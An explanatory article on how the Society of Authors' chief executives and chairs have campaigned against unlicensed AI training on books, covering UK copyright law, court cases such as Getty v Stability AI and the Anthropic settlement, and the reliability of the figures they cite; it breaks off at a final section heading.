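# The Society of Authors' leaders on AI: Nicola Solomon, Anna Ganley and the elected chairs

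## Who speaks for the Society of Authors, and what the dispute over AI training is about

The Society of Authors is the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. It was founded in 1884 and says on its website that it has 12,500 members. Since 2022 its leaders have campaigned over generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Developers have put authors' books into those collections without asking or paying, and the leaders want that to stop. Four people have led the campaign: the chief executives Nicola Solomon and Anna Ganley, and the novelists Joanne Harris and Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, whom fellow authors elected as chair.

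### Who decides and who speaks

Power lies with the management committee, the Society's board of directors. Full members elect eight to fourteen of their number to it for three-year terms, under articles of association that the Society of Authors (2022) amended in November 2022. The committee meets six times a year and sets strategy and policy, according to The Bookseller (2024), the British publishing trade magazine. It elects one of its members as chair for two years, may re-elect that person once, and can remove the chair at any time. The Bookseller (2023) expected the wider membership to elect a new chair in January 2024, but under the bye-laws only the committee votes.

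The committee also appoints the chief executive, who is paid to run the staff and is usually the Society's public voice. She has little formal power, since she cannot belong to the committee and may speak but not vote at its meetings, but she has more influence than these limits suggest. When Ganley was appointed, The Bookseller described the job as agreeing priorities with the committee and then negotiating the strategy and its delivery.

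Members can overrule all of these people. Any ten can put a resolution to a general meeting, and thirty-five can force the committee to call a meeting. A simple majority can direct the committee to take or not take a particular step, because the nominees who hold the company's shares must vote as the members resolve. In 2022, during a quarrel about free speech, members voted on whether Harris should stand down, and she kept her post by a wide margin.

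The Society's fellows elect its president, whose role is honorary. The novelist Philip Pullman resigned as president in 2022 after people inside and outside the Society pressed him to retract personal statements that others had mistaken for its official view. In a statement in Locus' *Pullman Steps Down as SoA President*, he said he had realised that he "would not be free to express my personal opinions" while he stayed. The president has no part in governing the Society, so Pullman's opinions were never its policy, whereas a chief executive speaking in her job is normally stating a position that the committee has set or can correct.

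Solomon was chief executive from 2011 to the end of April 2024. The Bookseller (2023) credited her with more than thirty years' experience in intellectual property and media law, part of it at the firm Finers Stephens Innocent. When she announced her retirement on 4 October 2023, Anderson noted in *In England* that she had also sat as a deputy district judge and chaired the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition of UK creators' organisations. Ganley took over in April 2024, though some accounts date her appointment to 2023. She had joined the staff in 2005 as maternity cover, managed the office, events and website at various times, and become chief operating officer in 2022.

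Harris, the author of *Chocolat*, served two terms as chair and stepped down in January 2024. The committee unanimously chose Fox O'Loughlin, who had been a member since 2019, to succeed her. Fox O'Loughlin writes crime novels as Sam Blake and once chaired the writers' association Irish PEN. In her first statement as chair, she listed AI first among the challenges ahead, before falling incomes.

### How training copies a book, and when that needs permission

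In training, an AI model learns from copies of existing works. To train a language model, a developer first gathers text from websites, bought e-books or pirate libraries and stores it on its own machines. Software cleans the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from those before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the right tokens more likely. The finished model is a file of those numbers. It contains no readable copy of a novel, although some models can reproduce long passages of some books. The clearest copying therefore happens early on, when the developer stores the complete text of the novel.

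In the UK, copyright arises as soon as an author writes a work down. It needs no registration and lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies all or a substantial part of a work in the UK needs the copyright owner's permission, called a licence, unless an exception applies. Storing a work electronically counts as copying.

One existing exception in UK copyright law comes close to covering AI training. Since 2014, anyone with lawful access to a work has been allowed to copy it for computer analysis solely for non-commercial research, and publishers cannot remove this right by contract. A university linguist can therefore run five thousand novels through a program to count their metaphors without asking permission, but a company training a chatbot for sale needs permission if it makes the copies in the UK.

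The political argument is about whether to change that. Ministers could widen the text and data mining exception, a rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, to cover commercial use, as the government proposed in 2022. They could widen it but let owners opt out, so that developers could use any work whose owner had not objected. The government leaned towards this option in its 2024 consultation. Or they could leave the Act alone and expect developers to buy licences.

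Suppose a company in London wants to train a commercial AI model on a British novelist's latest book. Under a broad copyright exception, it could buy one e-book, copy it and train on it. The novelist could not refuse, and nobody would have to tell her. If her publisher receives £4 for each e-book sold and pays her a quarter of that, a common rate, she would earn £1.

With an opt-out, the result turns on whether she or her publisher acted in time. If neither did, she again earns £1. If they attached a notice that the company's software can read, the company must leave the book out or come back with an offer, and she has some bargaining power. The trouble is practical. A notice on her own website does nothing about a copy that a stranger has posted elsewhere, and a notice that she adds after the training run does not take the novel out of the model. Heirs of dead authors may never hear that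 they need to object. (The Society has a direct interest here, since it manages 58 literary estates by Anderson's count.)

Under licensing, the company has to ask to use her book, and it can't use it if she doesn't answer. She can refuse, limit the licence to a few years, or name a price. If the company paid a hypothetical £500 and her contract split such income equally with the publisher, she would get £250. The real sum might be disappointing, because a developer that wants hundreds of thousands of books can do without hers. That is why authors' bodies tend to favour collective licences. Her contract may also leave the decision with the publisher. She can't stop a model from producing a rival thriller in her style in any of these cases, because copyright protects an author's wording but not style or general ideas.

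Developers reply that tracing and paying the owners of millions of works is slow and expensive, and that if a country insists on it, companies may train their models elsewhere, leaving novelists with neither control nor money. The British litigation so far gives this argument some support.

### Is unlicensed training "theft"?

The Society's leaders have often called the copying of books for AI training theft. In English law, that description is wrong. The Theft Act 1968 defines theft as dishonestly taking another person's property, intending to deprive them of it permanently. When a company copies a novel, the novelist still has the book and the copyright. The legal term is copyright infringement, which is mainly a civil wrong, though some commercial dealing in infringing copies is a crime.

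The leaders presumably mean, more loosely, that a company took what the law reserves for the author, made money from it and paid nothing. This is a fair description if the copying was unlawful, which in the cases so far has depended on where the developer trained its model and how it got the works.

In the leading British case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the use of its photographs in training. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which the law firm Slaughter and May explains as a claim about later dealings in infringing goods. Getty argued that the model was itself an infringing copy and that Stability had brought it into the UK.

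Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted, according to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), that an infringing "article" can be intangible, as software is, but found that Stable Diffusion does not contain or store reproductions of the pictures it was trained on. Getty won only a limited finding on its trade marks. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", and recorded in her order that the court had not ruled on the training claim, as Mondaq reported. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. As Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warned that week, it leaves other questions open, the largest being whether training in the UK without a licence infringes copyright.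 The Society has a strong case, on the wording of the 1988 Act, that commercial training without a licence does infringe. The courts did not test that case in *Getty*, and if the High Court's reasoning stands, a developer can train abroad and offer the model to British customers without infringing on this ground.

US courts, unlike British ones, apply a general defence of fair use, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. UK law has only a list of specific exceptions. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use, because the company was using them to build something very different from the books themselves. He also ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download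 pirated copies to keep as a permanent library. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises this as a rule that companies may train on books they have bought legally but not on illegal copies. That is roughly right, though the wrong Alsup identified was taking and keeping the pirated copies. Like the Society's leaders, he used the word "theft", but he applied it to the downloads. His ruling therefore supports the leaders when they use the word about pirate libraries, but goes against them when they use it about training itself.

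Anthropic settled before a trial on the piracy claim. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion fund in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The fund comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed books, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Authors and publishers had claimed for 91.3% of the books by April. In exchange for the money, they give up claims over Anthropic's past copying but keep any claims about what Claude has produced or about the company's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

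A book qualifies only if someone registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. UK copyright needs no registration, so a British author could hold a valid copyright and receive nothing even if her novel was in the pirate library.

Authors who do qualify usually share the money with their publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that each claimed book will bring $3,127 after fees and costs. If the publisher's contract is still in force, the default split gives the publisher half, which leaves the author about $1,560. That is a useful sum compared with median earnings from writing, which The Bookseller put at £7,000 a year in 2023, but it is a one-off. Publishers receive far more in total. Bloomsbury, with 14,087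 listed titles, stands to receive about $21 million. Three law firms, two of them acting jointly, have appealed over fees, and one class member has appealed over the terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books. Despite the appeals, the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

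The settlement sets no precedent for other AI companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* stressed, and it ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's view of training. The first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use came in another case, on 29 September 2026, and went against the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross had infringed it.

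Campaigners disagree about how widely the ruling applies. Kevin Madigan (2026), published by a rights holders' group, takes that group's view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a US group that favours wide access to knowledge, attacked the decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The court treated the matter as an "ordinary copyright case", the phrase quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross had trained a direct competitor on Thomson Reuters' material, and its tool retrieved existing judgments and wrote nothing new. A novelist suing the maker of a chatbot would find it harder to show that the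 product replaces her book. The ruling also does not bind the federal courts in California, where Bartz sued.

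## Nicola Solomon and Joanne Harris set the Society's position, 2022 to April 2024

### The exception that ministers dropped

On 28 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government announced that it would let anyone with lawful access to a copyright work copy it for computer analysis, including to train commercial AI models. Ministers said in *Artificial Intelligence and IP* that the UK could set its own copyright rules now that it had left the EU, and that the change would help attract AI developers. Copyright owners would still be able to charge for access to their works, but they could not charge extra for the analysis or opt out of it. The lack of an opt-out made this the most permissive option in the consultation, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining*.

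Publishing bodies protested to the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, that any entity anywhere could mine text "for free", according to the Publishers Association's *The Publishers Content Forum raise concerns over new copyright exception*. This was a slight overstatement because a developer would still have needed lawful access to a copy, though that might have meant only one sale for a novelist.

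Solomon's objections from that year are hard to find. The fullest early statement of her side's case is the Creators' Rights Alliance's *written evidence (LLM0039)* to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, the year she spoke to MPs as the coalition's chair. The Alliance wanted the government to rule out any exception that let platforms use creators' work without their express permission. It also rejected opt-outs, arguing that creators cannot object to uses they don't know about. That argument is too strong, because an author can post a general notice without knowing who will use her book.

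The plan lasted seven months. On 17 January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the Intellectual Property Office to pause it immediately, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. On 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the proposals "were not correct" and would not go ahead. The transcript, in the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests that the Society was one of many objectors. Sarah Olney, the MP who opened the debate, quoted objections from UK Music, the actors' union Equity, the Publishers Content Forum and the Design and Artists Copyright Society, but none from the Society.

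Freeman told MPs that researchers struggled to trace the owners of material online, that some of the issues were "still worth pursuing", and that creators should be able to opt out or license their work. In a written answer of 2 May, published in UK Parliament's *Copyright* (2023), he promised a code of practice by the summer in place of the exception. The 2024 consultation proposed the exception again, with an opt-out.

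### An open letter, a lawsuit and Books3

By then ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for authors. In June 2023 the Society published advice to help authors protect their work and said that AI was "already having a direct impact on SoA members" (quoted in WritersServices, 2023).

In July Solomon said that she and her colleagues "fully support" an open letter from the Authors Guild, the largest US professional organisation for writers. Nearly 8,000 people had signed it, including Margaret Atwood and Philip Pullman, according to The Guardian (2023). The signatories asked the heads of OpenAI, Meta and other companies to get permission to use copyright works and to pay for past and continuing use. They also wanted to be paid when AI output used their works, "whether or not the outputs are infringing under current law".

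Solomon called consent, credit and compensation "bedrocks of our intellectual property regime". That reasonably supports the demands for permission and payment for copying. The demand about output went further, because it included payment even where the law might give authors no claim. Solomon did not distinguish between these demands in her statement.

The Society also backed the novelists Mona Awad and Paul Tremblay's lawsuit against OpenAI. The novelists argued that ChatGPT could summarise their books only if OpenAI had trained it on them. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, told The Guardian that this could be difficult to prove. He said ChatGPT might work "exactly the same" without the novels, since it could have learned about them from readers' discussions online. His point helps to explain why Solomon kept asking for transparency. Authors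 who cannot see the training data have to guess from the output whether their books were used, and a plot summary is weak evidence that they were.

In September authors were able to see some training data when The Atlantic published details of Books3, a dataset of more than 191,000 books. The programmer Shawn Presser had assembled it in 2020 from pirated e-books, and Meta had disclosed that it used Books3 to train its first Llama model. Harris, then the Society's chair, wrote on Twitter that "Eighteen of my books are on this database" and that they "have already been used to train AI without my consent". Barr (2023) quoted her in the Independent article *My novel was stolen by a robot*.

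Her complaint had stronger evidence behind it than Awad and Tremblay's argument from summaries, because the books were in a collection that a named company said it had used. Barr, a novelist on the list, wrote that OpenAI had used the books too, though OpenAI had not disclosed using Books3. He also counted Jane Austen and Walter Scott among the victims, though their works have been out of copyright for generations. A title's presence in Books3 does not settle whether anyone broke British law.

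Solomon did nearly all the public work on AI. The Books3 post is the only statement on the subject from Harris's time as chair that is easy to find. The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns* lists Harris among those who discussed their worries about AI at a House of Commons reception in December 2024, after she had stepped down.

### Solomon's evidence to MPs

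On 19 September 2023 Solomon appeared before the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee as chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance. She spent most of her time on low pay and bad contracts, according to the transcript of *Creator remuneration* (2023). She said that authors sign contracts for the life of copyright, and that creators give up rights before anyone can tell what those rights will be worth. Her example was a performer who agrees to a body scan when nobody can do much with it and later finds that the rights have gone.

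AI came up at the end, when the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked Solomon to add briefly to his list of principles. She said that developers must pay for all uses, disclose what goes into their systems and what comes out, and let creators refuse. She also wanted good enforcement and an end to deepfakes. She wanted the Intellectual Property Office to "stand up and say that it is copyright infringement", and Parliament to legislate if people still disagreed. The office could have published an opinion, but only a court could have settled the point. By asking for legislation as a fallback, Solomon partly conceded that the law was open to dispute.

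Solomon expected licensing to produce "micropayments", so she favoured collective schemes. She agreed with Brennan that part of the money could support new talent. Small payments would establish the principle that developers must ask and pay, but they would do little for a translator whose publisher had stopped commissioning her. By late 2023 Solomon was talking more about lost work.

The Society told the Lords inquiry that AI systems "would simply collapse" without access to creators' work. A peer repeated the claim in the debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. But developers could fall back on licensed and out-of-copyright text, so their systems would be more likely to get worse than to collapse.

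### Did KPMG say that 43% of writing jobs would go?

On 27 November 2023 Solomon spoke at FutureBook, The Bookseller's annual conference. The Bookseller reported that she quoted an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that AI would take 43% of writing jobs. KPMG's *Generative AI and the UK labour market* (2023) actually estimated that AI could automate 43% of the *tasks* done by authors, writers and translators.

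KPMG treated a job as a bundle of tasks. If software takes over some, the worker may spend the time saved on the rest, or on new work such as checking the software's output. KPMG expected new tasks of this kind to offset about half of the initial saving in labour across the economy, and thought a substantial rise in unemployment unlikely. It also expected AI to save less time on essays and other creative work than on searching and summarising documents, because people would have to keep refining the results.

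So the figure does not support the claim. A copywriter who can produce the same number of brochures in little more than half the time might take on more clients and earn more, or her clients might cut her fee or do the job themselves. We can't tell which from KPMG's percentage. KPMG's reassurance about unemployment is also limited, because the firm was judging the AI systems of mid-2023, which were much weaker than today's.

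The Alliance's evidence to the Lords is easy to misread in a similar way. It cites an early OpenAI study for an "exposure risk" of 68.8% among poets, lyricists and creative writers. The study counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, so exposure measures usefulness as much as danger.

Solomon's main argument at FutureBook was that writers "can't afford" to lose copywriting, research and editing jobs to machines, because that work gives authors a foothold while they build a career. Typical earnings from writing are so low that her argument is plausible even if AI takes much less than 43% of the work. She asked for funding and training to help writers use the new tools, and for a regulatory system that would remove infringing material and compensate its creators.

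### The survey of January 2024

The Society soon had figures of its own. Throughout January 2024 it surveyed its members and other authors about generative AI, and 787 people replied. The release, which downthetubes reprinted in *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators...* (2024), gives these results for the two groups that reported the most harm:

| | Illustrators | Translators |
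|---|---|---|
| Had already lost work because of generative AI | 26% | 36% |
| Said AI had reduced the value of their income from work | 37% | 43% |
| Expected AI to harm their future income | 78% | 77% |
| Had used generative AI in their work | 12% | 37% |

At most about 6% of the Society's members replied, and they chose whether to take part, so people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. For example, if 100 of 1,000 illustrators replied and 26 of them had lost work, the share among all 1,000 might be 26%, but it could be as low as 2.6% if everyone who had lost work replied. Respondents also had to judge the cause, and an illustrator who gets fewer commissions may not know whether AI, a competitor or a smaller budget is to blame.

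A survey like this can show that some working translators and illustrators attributed losses to AI by early 2024, but not how many people in either profession had suffered them. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports the same four figures for lost work and falling earnings from a later campaign document, but this repetition is not new evidence. In a later survey described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of the novelists surveyed reported lost income, which suggests that the harm has spread to them.

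Solomon gave some of the results early, at the London Book Fair in March. She asked whether this was "anti-progress panic brought on by the Daily Mail", as other people were suggesting, and said it was not, because the Society had asked about work that people had already lost. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the harm is imaginary, but it doesn't show how large the harm is. At the same event, according to Publishers Weekly's *How Will AI Change Life for Literary Translators* (2024), she objected to the word "trained". "These machines cannot be trained because they are machines," she said. "They copy things." She was right that gathering the books involves copying them, but the training that follows is a different process.

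### After the Society: "Luddite" and "beguiled"

Solomon was still speaking for the Creators' Rights Alliance in August 2024, when it wrote to AI companies to say that they had no permission to use its creators' works without a licence. The New Publishing Standard, a trade news site, called her the Society's "lately departed Chief Luddite". Its writer complained that she had never followed up her forecast about 43% of writing jobs, which was fair. The writer also belonged to three of the organisations behind the letter and said that none had asked for a view. On this account Solomon was hypocritical, because she told AI companies to consult creators but had not consulted them herself.

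The charge of hypocrisy is weak against the letter. Copyright already withholds permission until the owner gives it, and the Alliance left its creators free to agree licences, so a member who wanted to sell to an AI company lost nothing. The charge is stronger against the Alliance's claims about its size. Solomon told MPs that its member organisations represented "probably 500,000 creators", while the Alliance said more than 400,000 in its evidence to the Lords. Someone who belongs to three of these organisations may be counted three times, and joining a union does not mean agreeing with all its policies.

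Solomon had already answered the "Luddite" charge when she commented on the survey. "No one expects generative AI to be un-invented," she said, calling it potentially "a powerful and useful tool" that should support human work, not become a cheap replacement for it. In January 2025 she told The Bookseller that licensing was "absolutely the way forward" if creators entered into it freely. She wanted authors to be paid and to have the right to refuse. Her critics can still reply that a veto over every book would make training so slow and expensive that demanding one comes close to opposing AI.

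She gave that interview after receiving an OBE in the New Year Honours, and in it she attacked the government's plan for an exception with an opt-out. She said ministers had been "beguiled by big tech" because technology companies could afford lobbyists in Whitehall and creators could not. The companies do have more money, but creators' organisations had helped to defeat the 2022 plan. Solomon also said that before the consultation officials had called in bodies from across the creative industries and heard them reject an opt-out. Ministers had listened and disagreed, which does not show that they were beguiled. The culture department justified the proposal by saying that the law was in dispute and the uncertainty was holding back both sectors. It promised not to act until it had a practical plan that gave creators more control.

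Solomon also said the plan would breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The convention limits the exceptions countries may make and forbids them to make copyright depend on formalities. Her reading is arguable, but the EU, whose members all belong to the convention, adopted an opt-out for commercial mining in 2019. She had a stronger practical objection, which was that creators cannot enforce an opt-out without knowing what a company has used.

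In 2023 the Alliance had ruled out an opt-out permanently. She instead named conditions that ministers would have to meet "before opt out could even be considered": effective enforcement, a system in which creators need object only once, and the safeguards in the EU's copyright directive. She said those safeguards require companies to tell creators how they use a work and what they earn from it, pay creators fairly, and return rights they leave unused.

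Her last warning was to publishers, who might be tempted to license books for AI training without asking. She said they should start by assuming that they do not own that right. When she joined the Society, it had checked authors' contracts for e-book rights and found that most did not include them.

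## Anna Ganley's campaign against unlicensed training, April 2024 to September 2026

### The letters of August 2024

At an extraordinary general meeting on 2 May 2024, two days after Solomon left, the members gave Ganley her first instructions on AI. They resolved that they did not consent to developers using their works for generative AI, and that the Society should write to the developers to say so.

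The Creators' Rights Alliance's letter *Protected Works* (2024), dated 7 August, went out in the names of 21 organisations, including the Society, Equity, the Musicians' Union and the National Union of Journalists. Later that month the Society sent its own letter to companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta, The Bookseller reported.

In their letters, the Society and the Alliance both refused the companies permission to use members' works to train, develop or operate AI models unless the members had agreed a licence. The Society gave the companies seven days to acknowledge its letter and 21 to reply in full. It wanted them to identify the works they had used, ask before using more, pay for past and future use, credit authors, and remove works on request. The Alliance added that a developer who licenses a whole catalogue should check that each creator in it has agreed.

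The demand for removal is the hardest to meet. A company can delete a novel from its stored collection, but a trained model holds no separate copy to delete. Isabelle Doran, the Alliance's vice-chair, later acknowledged to peers that machines "cannot yet unlearn".

The letters changed little in the UK, where a company that needs a licence needs one whether or not the author has written to it. They may have mattered more in the EU, because Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining, even commercially, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The law firm Wiggin, in *Generative AI*, presumed that the Society's letter was meant as such a reservation, although the letter does not say so. Another firm, Lewis Silkin, thought that both letters might serve as one. That is doubtful, because the directive gives machine-readable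 notices as its example of a proper reservation for online works, and the software that gathers training data would not detect a reservation made in a letter. The Alliance's letter also lists no titles, so a company willing to comply would not know which books to leave out.

Ganley later said that she and the Alliance had written to more than 70 companies and heard back from very few. In *Great exploitations*, an article for the Fabian Society, she reported that those who replied had relied on "fair use". She answered that fair use and its UK counterpart, fair dealing, apply only in "a handful of specific, non-commercial cases". She was wrong about American law, under which Anthropic had already won a ruling that commercial training was fair use. She was only partly right about British law, under which fair dealing for research must be non-commercial but a newspaper can rely on fair dealing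 to quote a novel in a review. None of the British categories obviously covers training a commercial model, so her conclusion about copying in the UK may well be right even though her reason is wrong.

### The opt-out plan and the Meta protest

The government opened its consultation on 17 December 2024. It said it wanted developers to have wide, lawful access to high-quality material so that they would build leading models in the UK, while copyright owners kept control and could be paid. It preferred a copyright exception that would allow training unless owners opted out, together with transparency rules.

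The newsletter againstthebox quoted the Society's objection that this would worsen the "value transfer" from creative professionals to technology companies. Ganley also complained that ministers had published their AI Opportunities Action Plan before the consultation closed, which suggested to her that they had already decided. Her suspicion was understandable, but ministers eventually gave up their preferred option.

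On 20 March 2025 The Atlantic reported, citing documents from an American lawsuit, that Meta had used Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate collection of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, to develop its Llama 3 model. Abie Longstaff, who chairs the Society's group for children's writers and illustrators, wrote in the Independent that Meta had considered buying licences and found the process "incredibly slow" and "unreasonably expensive". This was much better evidence than authors had in 2023, because it suggested that Meta knew licences were available and took the books anyway.

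The Society replied with an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Ganley and Fox O'Loughlin signed it first, followed by authors including Kazuo Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard and Joanne Harris. The online version, the Society of Authors' *Protect authors’ livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*, has gathered 51,111 signatures. The signatories asserted that there "can be no question" that scraping authors' works for AI training is unlawful in the UK, but no court had decided that, and Meta might have done its copying outside the UK. They also asked Nandy to summon Meta's executives to Parliament. Ministers have no power to do this, because select committees call witnesses, and even they cannot compel people who are abroad.

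On 3 April authors marched to Meta's office in King's Cross, London. The AFP reporter James Pheby counted about 100 of them (*Authors hold London protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI*), while the book site LoveReading put the number at more than 150. The novelist AJ West, who organised the event, brought a letter of complaint, but the doors were locked, so the protesters posted it instead.

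Fox O'Loughlin made her best-known statement on AI that day. If Meta had broken into authors' houses and stolen their laptops, she said, "we'd call the police", but "they can't help us" with this, so authors were turning to the government. The comparison has the same legal flaw as the word "theft", but she was right that authors could not leave the matter to the police. An author has to bring the case herself and risk the legal costs, and few professional writers can afford to sue Meta.

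### The fight over disclosure

The Society's next chance came with the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose the copyright material they used. Peers backed her twice. On 14 May 2025 ministers blocked the amendment in the Commons by invoking financial privilege, which lets MPs overrule the Lords on proposals that cost public money.

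The minister Chris Bryant argued, according to The Bookseller, that the amendment would "do nothing" to ensure copyright protection. He said words, images and music would probably need different technical solutions, and that ministers should deal with the issue as a whole. Ganley called the outcome an injustice and said the government seemed content to let the copying continue for the sake of the technology sector.

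That charge was about motives, and Bryant's argument deserved a better answer. Disclosure gives a copyright owner the evidence she needs to sue or ask for a fee, though it does not stop anyone from copying her book. A duty to keep and publish records might have given Getty the evidence it lacked about where Stability AI had trained its model.

The Act passed in June without Kidron's amendment. Ministers instead had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 2026. Doran told the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists that campaigners had won only two concessions, though she thought the pressure had mattered.

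### "We are not against AI"

"We are not against AI," Ganley said in New Writing South's *AI is the biggest threat to writers, and the livelihoods of writers* (March 2025). She said many members used AI tools for prompts and to speed up their work. She objected to companies that took books without permission or payment and then sold systems whose output could compete with those books. In *AI*, an article for the Writing Platform, Ganley praised Hannah Silva's *My Child, the Algorithm*, which Silva built partly from conversations with an early language model.

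A survey of 13,574 writers by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects and pays out royalties for writers, suggests that Ganley speaks for most of them. About 81% said they would welcome a collective licence for AI use, Publishers Weekly reported, and large majorities wanted training to require permission and fair payment. So these writers do not reject training outright, but few companies had met their conditions.

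On 4 November 2025 Ganley took this case to the Lords. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), shows her opening with a tale of Robin Hood in which rich companies steal from creators. She said the UK had a "gold standard" copyright system that needed no changes. What it lacked was regulation to make companies obey it. Asked for specific recommendations, she gave five:

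- a framework of transparency rules, including compulsory disclosure of the particular works used in training
- records that outsiders can audit
- openness about how AI systems operate and make decisions
- clear labels on AI-generated output
- international consistency

This list does not include payment for past use, although she had called for it earlier in the session. She did not propose a way to decide who should be paid or how much.

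Her demand for "no change" leaves a serious gap. On the day she gave evidence, the High Court ruled against Getty. If that ruling stands, existing copyright law, even if well enforced, will not give authors what Ganley wants from companies that train their models abroad. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, sitting beside her, compared such models to products made abroad from stolen British goods. The international consistency Ganley requested would help close this gap, but Parliament cannot deliver it alone.

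The peers put several of the developers' arguments to the witnesses. Viscount Colville said he had been told that listing every web address in a training set would hold back small AI companies. Ganley had already cited the *Bartz* case as proof that developers can disclose their data, but the case shows only that a large company can produce a list of books it downloaded from pirate libraries once authors have taken it to court. It doesn't show that a start-up could list the millions of web pages it has copied, and Ganley did not say whether small companies should have lighter duties.

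Lord Knight passed on a Silicon Valley investor's argument that AI should be treated no differently from people, who read books, take inspiration from them and write their own without anyone objecting unless they plagiarise. Ganley replied by turning to labelling, and described copycat books that appear on retailers' sites within a day of an event and disappoint the people who buy them. Meredith answered more directly that human readers have lawful access to what they read because somebody has paid for it. His answer works against a company that uses pirate libraries, but not against one that buys the e-book. The stronger reply is that a person can read a novel without copying it, whereas a developer has to store a copy, which needs permission.

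Ganley had good evidence that AI companies will pay for material they cannot scrape. She pointed to licensing deals involving HarperCollins and academic publishers. She also told the peers that the right to license belongs to authors, so each deal needs their consent. Deals have not always had that consent. In 2024 academics protested when Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to their research in a deal worth $10 million. Large publishers have also done better than individuals. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency said, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that direct deals tended to be between the larger developers and the larger publishing and media companies.

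Ganley's most worrying example is literary translation, where licences would not solve the problem. She called literary translators "the canaries in the coalmine" because clients now ask them to correct machine translations for less than they would get for translating from scratch. In June 2025 the Society began a campaign to promote human translators. A model trained entirely on licensed books could also produce a cheap first draft, so a translator might get a small fee for the training and still lose the commission. Ganley tends to treat unlicensed copying and lost work as a single harm, but her remedies deal mainly with the copying.

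### Where her figures came from

Ganley told the Lords that 86% of authors had said AI advances had "already decreased their ability to earn". This figure appears to come from a survey that the Society ran in early 2025 to support its answer to the government's consultation. *Society of Authors AI survey*, a notice from the National Association of Writers in Education, invited anyone with an interest in copyright reform to take part anonymously, whether or not they were members. As in the 2024 survey, people whom AI had hurt may have been more likely to respond. The University of Cambridge's figure for novelists was 39%. Both results can be right about the people who answered, since novelists may be less exposed than copywriters or translators, but 86% is not a safe estimate for authors in general.

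The median income of £7,000 comes from a stronger study, which was not about AI. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed 60,000 authors in 2022 with funding from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. Ganley described the £7,000 as income from book sales, but it is the median annual income from all writing among authors who spend at least half their working time writing.

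Ganley also told the peers that authors' earnings had fallen by 60% over 16 years. That fall ran from 2006 to 2022, and in her Writing Platform article she noted that the figures came from "before the impact of AI had even begun to take hold". In the Lords she left this out and went straight to the 86%, so a listener could easily have blamed AI for both.

The average loss of £9,262 is the hardest figure to trace. Ganley named no survey or period for it. She called it a loss "per creator" across the industry, but it probably describes illustrators, because in both the Lords and the Fabian article she gave it just after saying that over a third of illustrators had lost commissions. Its meaning also depends on whether the average includes people who lost nothing. If a third of illustrators lost £9,262 each and the rest lost nothing, the average across all illustrators would be about £3,100.

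She said that 93% of members saw AI as an existential threat to their "ongoing employment". In the Fabian article, Ganley gave the same percentage for a threat to their "profession". These are different fears, since a novelist near retirement may worry about the profession but not about her own employment. In either case, the figure is a share of those who replied, not of all 12,500 members, and it measures what they expected rather than what had happened to them.

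### "Brave New World?" and the government's retreat

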